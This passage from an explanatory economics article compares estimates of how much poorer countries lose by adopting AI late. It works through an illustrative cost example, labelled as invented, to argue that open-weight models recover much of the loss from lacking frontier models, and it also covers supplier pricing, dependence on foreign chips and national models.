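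The expected lag depends on the kind of machine. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates that the price of using a language model falls at least ninefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold cost disadvantage would disappear in little more than a year. Robots, tractors and power lines get cheaper much more slowly, so a ten-year lag is more plausible for farms and factories than for office software. Price isn't the only obstacle, though. Latham-Proença cites an IMF study of activity on Windows computers, which found that people in poorer countries already use language models much less. He also draws on Comin and Mestieri's records of earlier technologies, in which slow adopters were six to eight years behind fast ones for the internet, personal computers and mobile phones. He adds a few years to account for lighter use.

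He points out that a fast acceleration and a long lag don't fit well together, because the same fall in costs would shorten both the acceleration and the lag. If machine costs halved every eighteen months instead of every three years, the lag would be five years and the gap would be 2.2 times.

Poorer countries still become much richer in this scenario. Using the note's inputs, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years with the lag, and to about $108,000 without it. The model does not cover whether the gap then closes, and it leaves out trade, migration and capital flows between countries. Latham-Proença makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries, so a large estimate supports his field, but he publishes the full calculation and calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet".

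The economist Daniel Björkegren, a co-author of *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026), is less sure that the gap has to be large. In an essay, *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, he notes that firms in rich countries are adding AI to existing office jobs, and poorer countries have few such jobs. But if AI could do whole projects without an expert to guide it, a small manufacturer could get product designs and advertising that it could never have paid people to produce. Poorer countries might then gain more from AI that replaces experts than from AI that assists them.

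The table compares the estimates on the same four questions.

| Estimate | How the country misses AI | What it uses instead | Late or permanent | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement Consulting Group | Adopts generative AI five years late | Its old methods | Late | Google |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | US government |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Doesn't adopt AI while others do | Its old methods, plus cheaper imports | Not known after ten years | OECD governments |
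| Alonso and colleagues | Uses fewer robots because wages are low | Cheap labour | Either, depending on whom robots replace | IMF, within a British-backed research programme |
| Coefficient Giving | Automates ten years late | Human workers | Gap remains after 25 years | A philanthropic funder |

None of these estimates covers the case in which a country without access to the strongest AI models uses slightly worse ones, which is what most such countries would do.

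### The next-best alternative to frontier AI

A few companies own the strongest models, usually called frontier models, and charge for access. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Comparing frontier AI with no AI leaves out this alternative, much as comparing railways with wagons leaves out a nearby river. As with Fogel's canals, the result depends on how good the alternative would be.

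By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the frontier. A November 2025 Microsoft report, quoted by the Council of Economic Advisers, found that only seven countries had a model among the world's 200 best, and that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, was 11 months behind the United States. Eleven months is probably a cautious figure for a country that has to rely on open-weight models.

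An 11-month lag makes a large difference to the software tasks a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete, by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Council reports that this length has doubled every seven months, and Latham-Proença cites a faster rate since 2023, about every 131 days. At those rates, a model 11 months behind can complete tasks between a third and a sixth as long as the frontier model can. If the best model can complete a task that takes a person two working days, the older one can complete a task that takes about three to five hours.

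Suppose a country has a national income of $100 billion, and its firms use frontier AI for office jobs that would take a person either an hour or a full day. An older open-weight model can do the one-hour jobs with slightly more checking, but it can't do the day-long jobs at all. The costs below are invented and include the time people spend checking.

| | One-hour jobs | Day-long jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
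| Jobs a year | 100 million | 5 million | |
| Cost of each by hand | $20 | $160 | |
| Cost with a frontier model | $10 | $80 | |
| Cost with an open-weight model | $11 | $160 (by hand) | |
| Social saving compared with no AI | $1 billion | $400 million | $1.4 billion |
| Social saving compared with the open-weight model | $100 million | $400 million | $500 million |

The frontier model is worth 1.4% of national income compared with no AI, and 0.5% compared with the open-weight model. Having the open-weight model therefore removes nearly two thirds of the loss from not having the frontier model. Most of the remaining loss comes from work the open-weight model can't do, much as most of Fogel's saving on farm goods came from places that boats couldn't reach. Both estimates are somewhat too high, because firms would have less of this work done if it cost more.

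The loss continues only while frontier models keep improving. If they stopped, open-weight models would be able to do the day-long jobs 11 months later, and the country would have lost less than $500 million in total. If they moved on to week-long jobs in the meantime, the country would be behind on those and would keep losing something every year. Staying 11 months behind is much better than never having AI, but the gap would not close by itself.

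For many uses in poor countries, even the open-weight model is more than people need. The World Bank recommends "small AI", cheap tools that work by text message or voice call where electricity and internet access are poor, such as weather forecasts for farmers. A farmer who needs only a forecast may lose nothing by not having the frontier model. Björkegren describes Kenyan entrepreneurs who developed ways to run AI models on the device itself because their connections were unreliable, and now find customers around the world.

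### Using AI without producing it

A country that buys AI from abroad saves money on its own work but pays part of the saving to the foreign supplier. If the supplier in the example charges $1 for each one-hour job and $8 for each day-long one, the country's firms pay it $140 million a year. If half of that is profit, the country would gain $70 million, or 0.07% of its income, by owning the supplier, compared with the $1.4 billion it saves by using AI. This is why Australia could do well in the 1990s with hardly any computer industry.

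The calculation changes if the supplier can raise its prices. If the country's firms had no alternative, it could charge them up to $1.4 billion more before they went back to doing the work by hand, but with the open-weight model available it could charge at most $500 million more. The open-weight model therefore benefits even firms that never use it, because it limits what they pay for the frontier model. Competition between frontier suppliers also limits prices, and both Björkegren and the World Bank advise governments to make sure they can switch between several suppliers.

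Profits would matter more if machines did most of the work, because most of the income would then go to whoever owned the machines. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, a follow-up to his Coefficient Giving post, Proenca (2026) argues that poor countries should do everything they can to help their firms acquire AI-equipped machines, and that it is a mistake to rely on buying shares in foreign AI companies or on remittances. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that many poor countries' governments are already heavily in debt and can't afford expensive AI industrial policies, whose full cost they often measure poorly. It recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses use AI.

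Neither of these positions requires a country to build its own models, and they differ mainly over how much a government should spend on helping firms buy machines. The case for spending a lot depends on machines doing most physical work fairly soon. If AI's gains stay near the OECD's estimates, a government that borrowed heavily to buy robots could lose more on the loans than its country would have lost by waiting.

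Dependence on foreign suppliers is a risk even when prices are low, because a foreign company or government could cut off access. European firms are already exposed. Implement Consulting Group cites a poll in which 45% of start-ups said that advanced AI from outside Europe was important to their business, and more than half of those bought it from North America. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can't be cut off from it, but the model would become outdated. At METR's rates of progress, a model two years out of date can complete tasks only a tenth to a fiftieth as long as those a frontier model can.

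The country would also need chips to run the model. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, based on a sample that covers only 10% to 20% of the total. Almost all Chinese models were trained on American hardware. A country that downloads a Chinese model therefore depends less on American AI companies but still depends on American chips.

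Some governments respond by paying for a national model, which adds little unless it is nearly as good as the frontier. In the example, a home-built model 11 months behind the frontier would do the same work as the open-weight one, which the country can download free. It would be worth paying for if it handled the national language much better, or as insurance in case foreign developers stopped publishing their models. But it would not recover the $400 million a year the country loses on day-long jobs, which is most of the cost of missing frontier AI.
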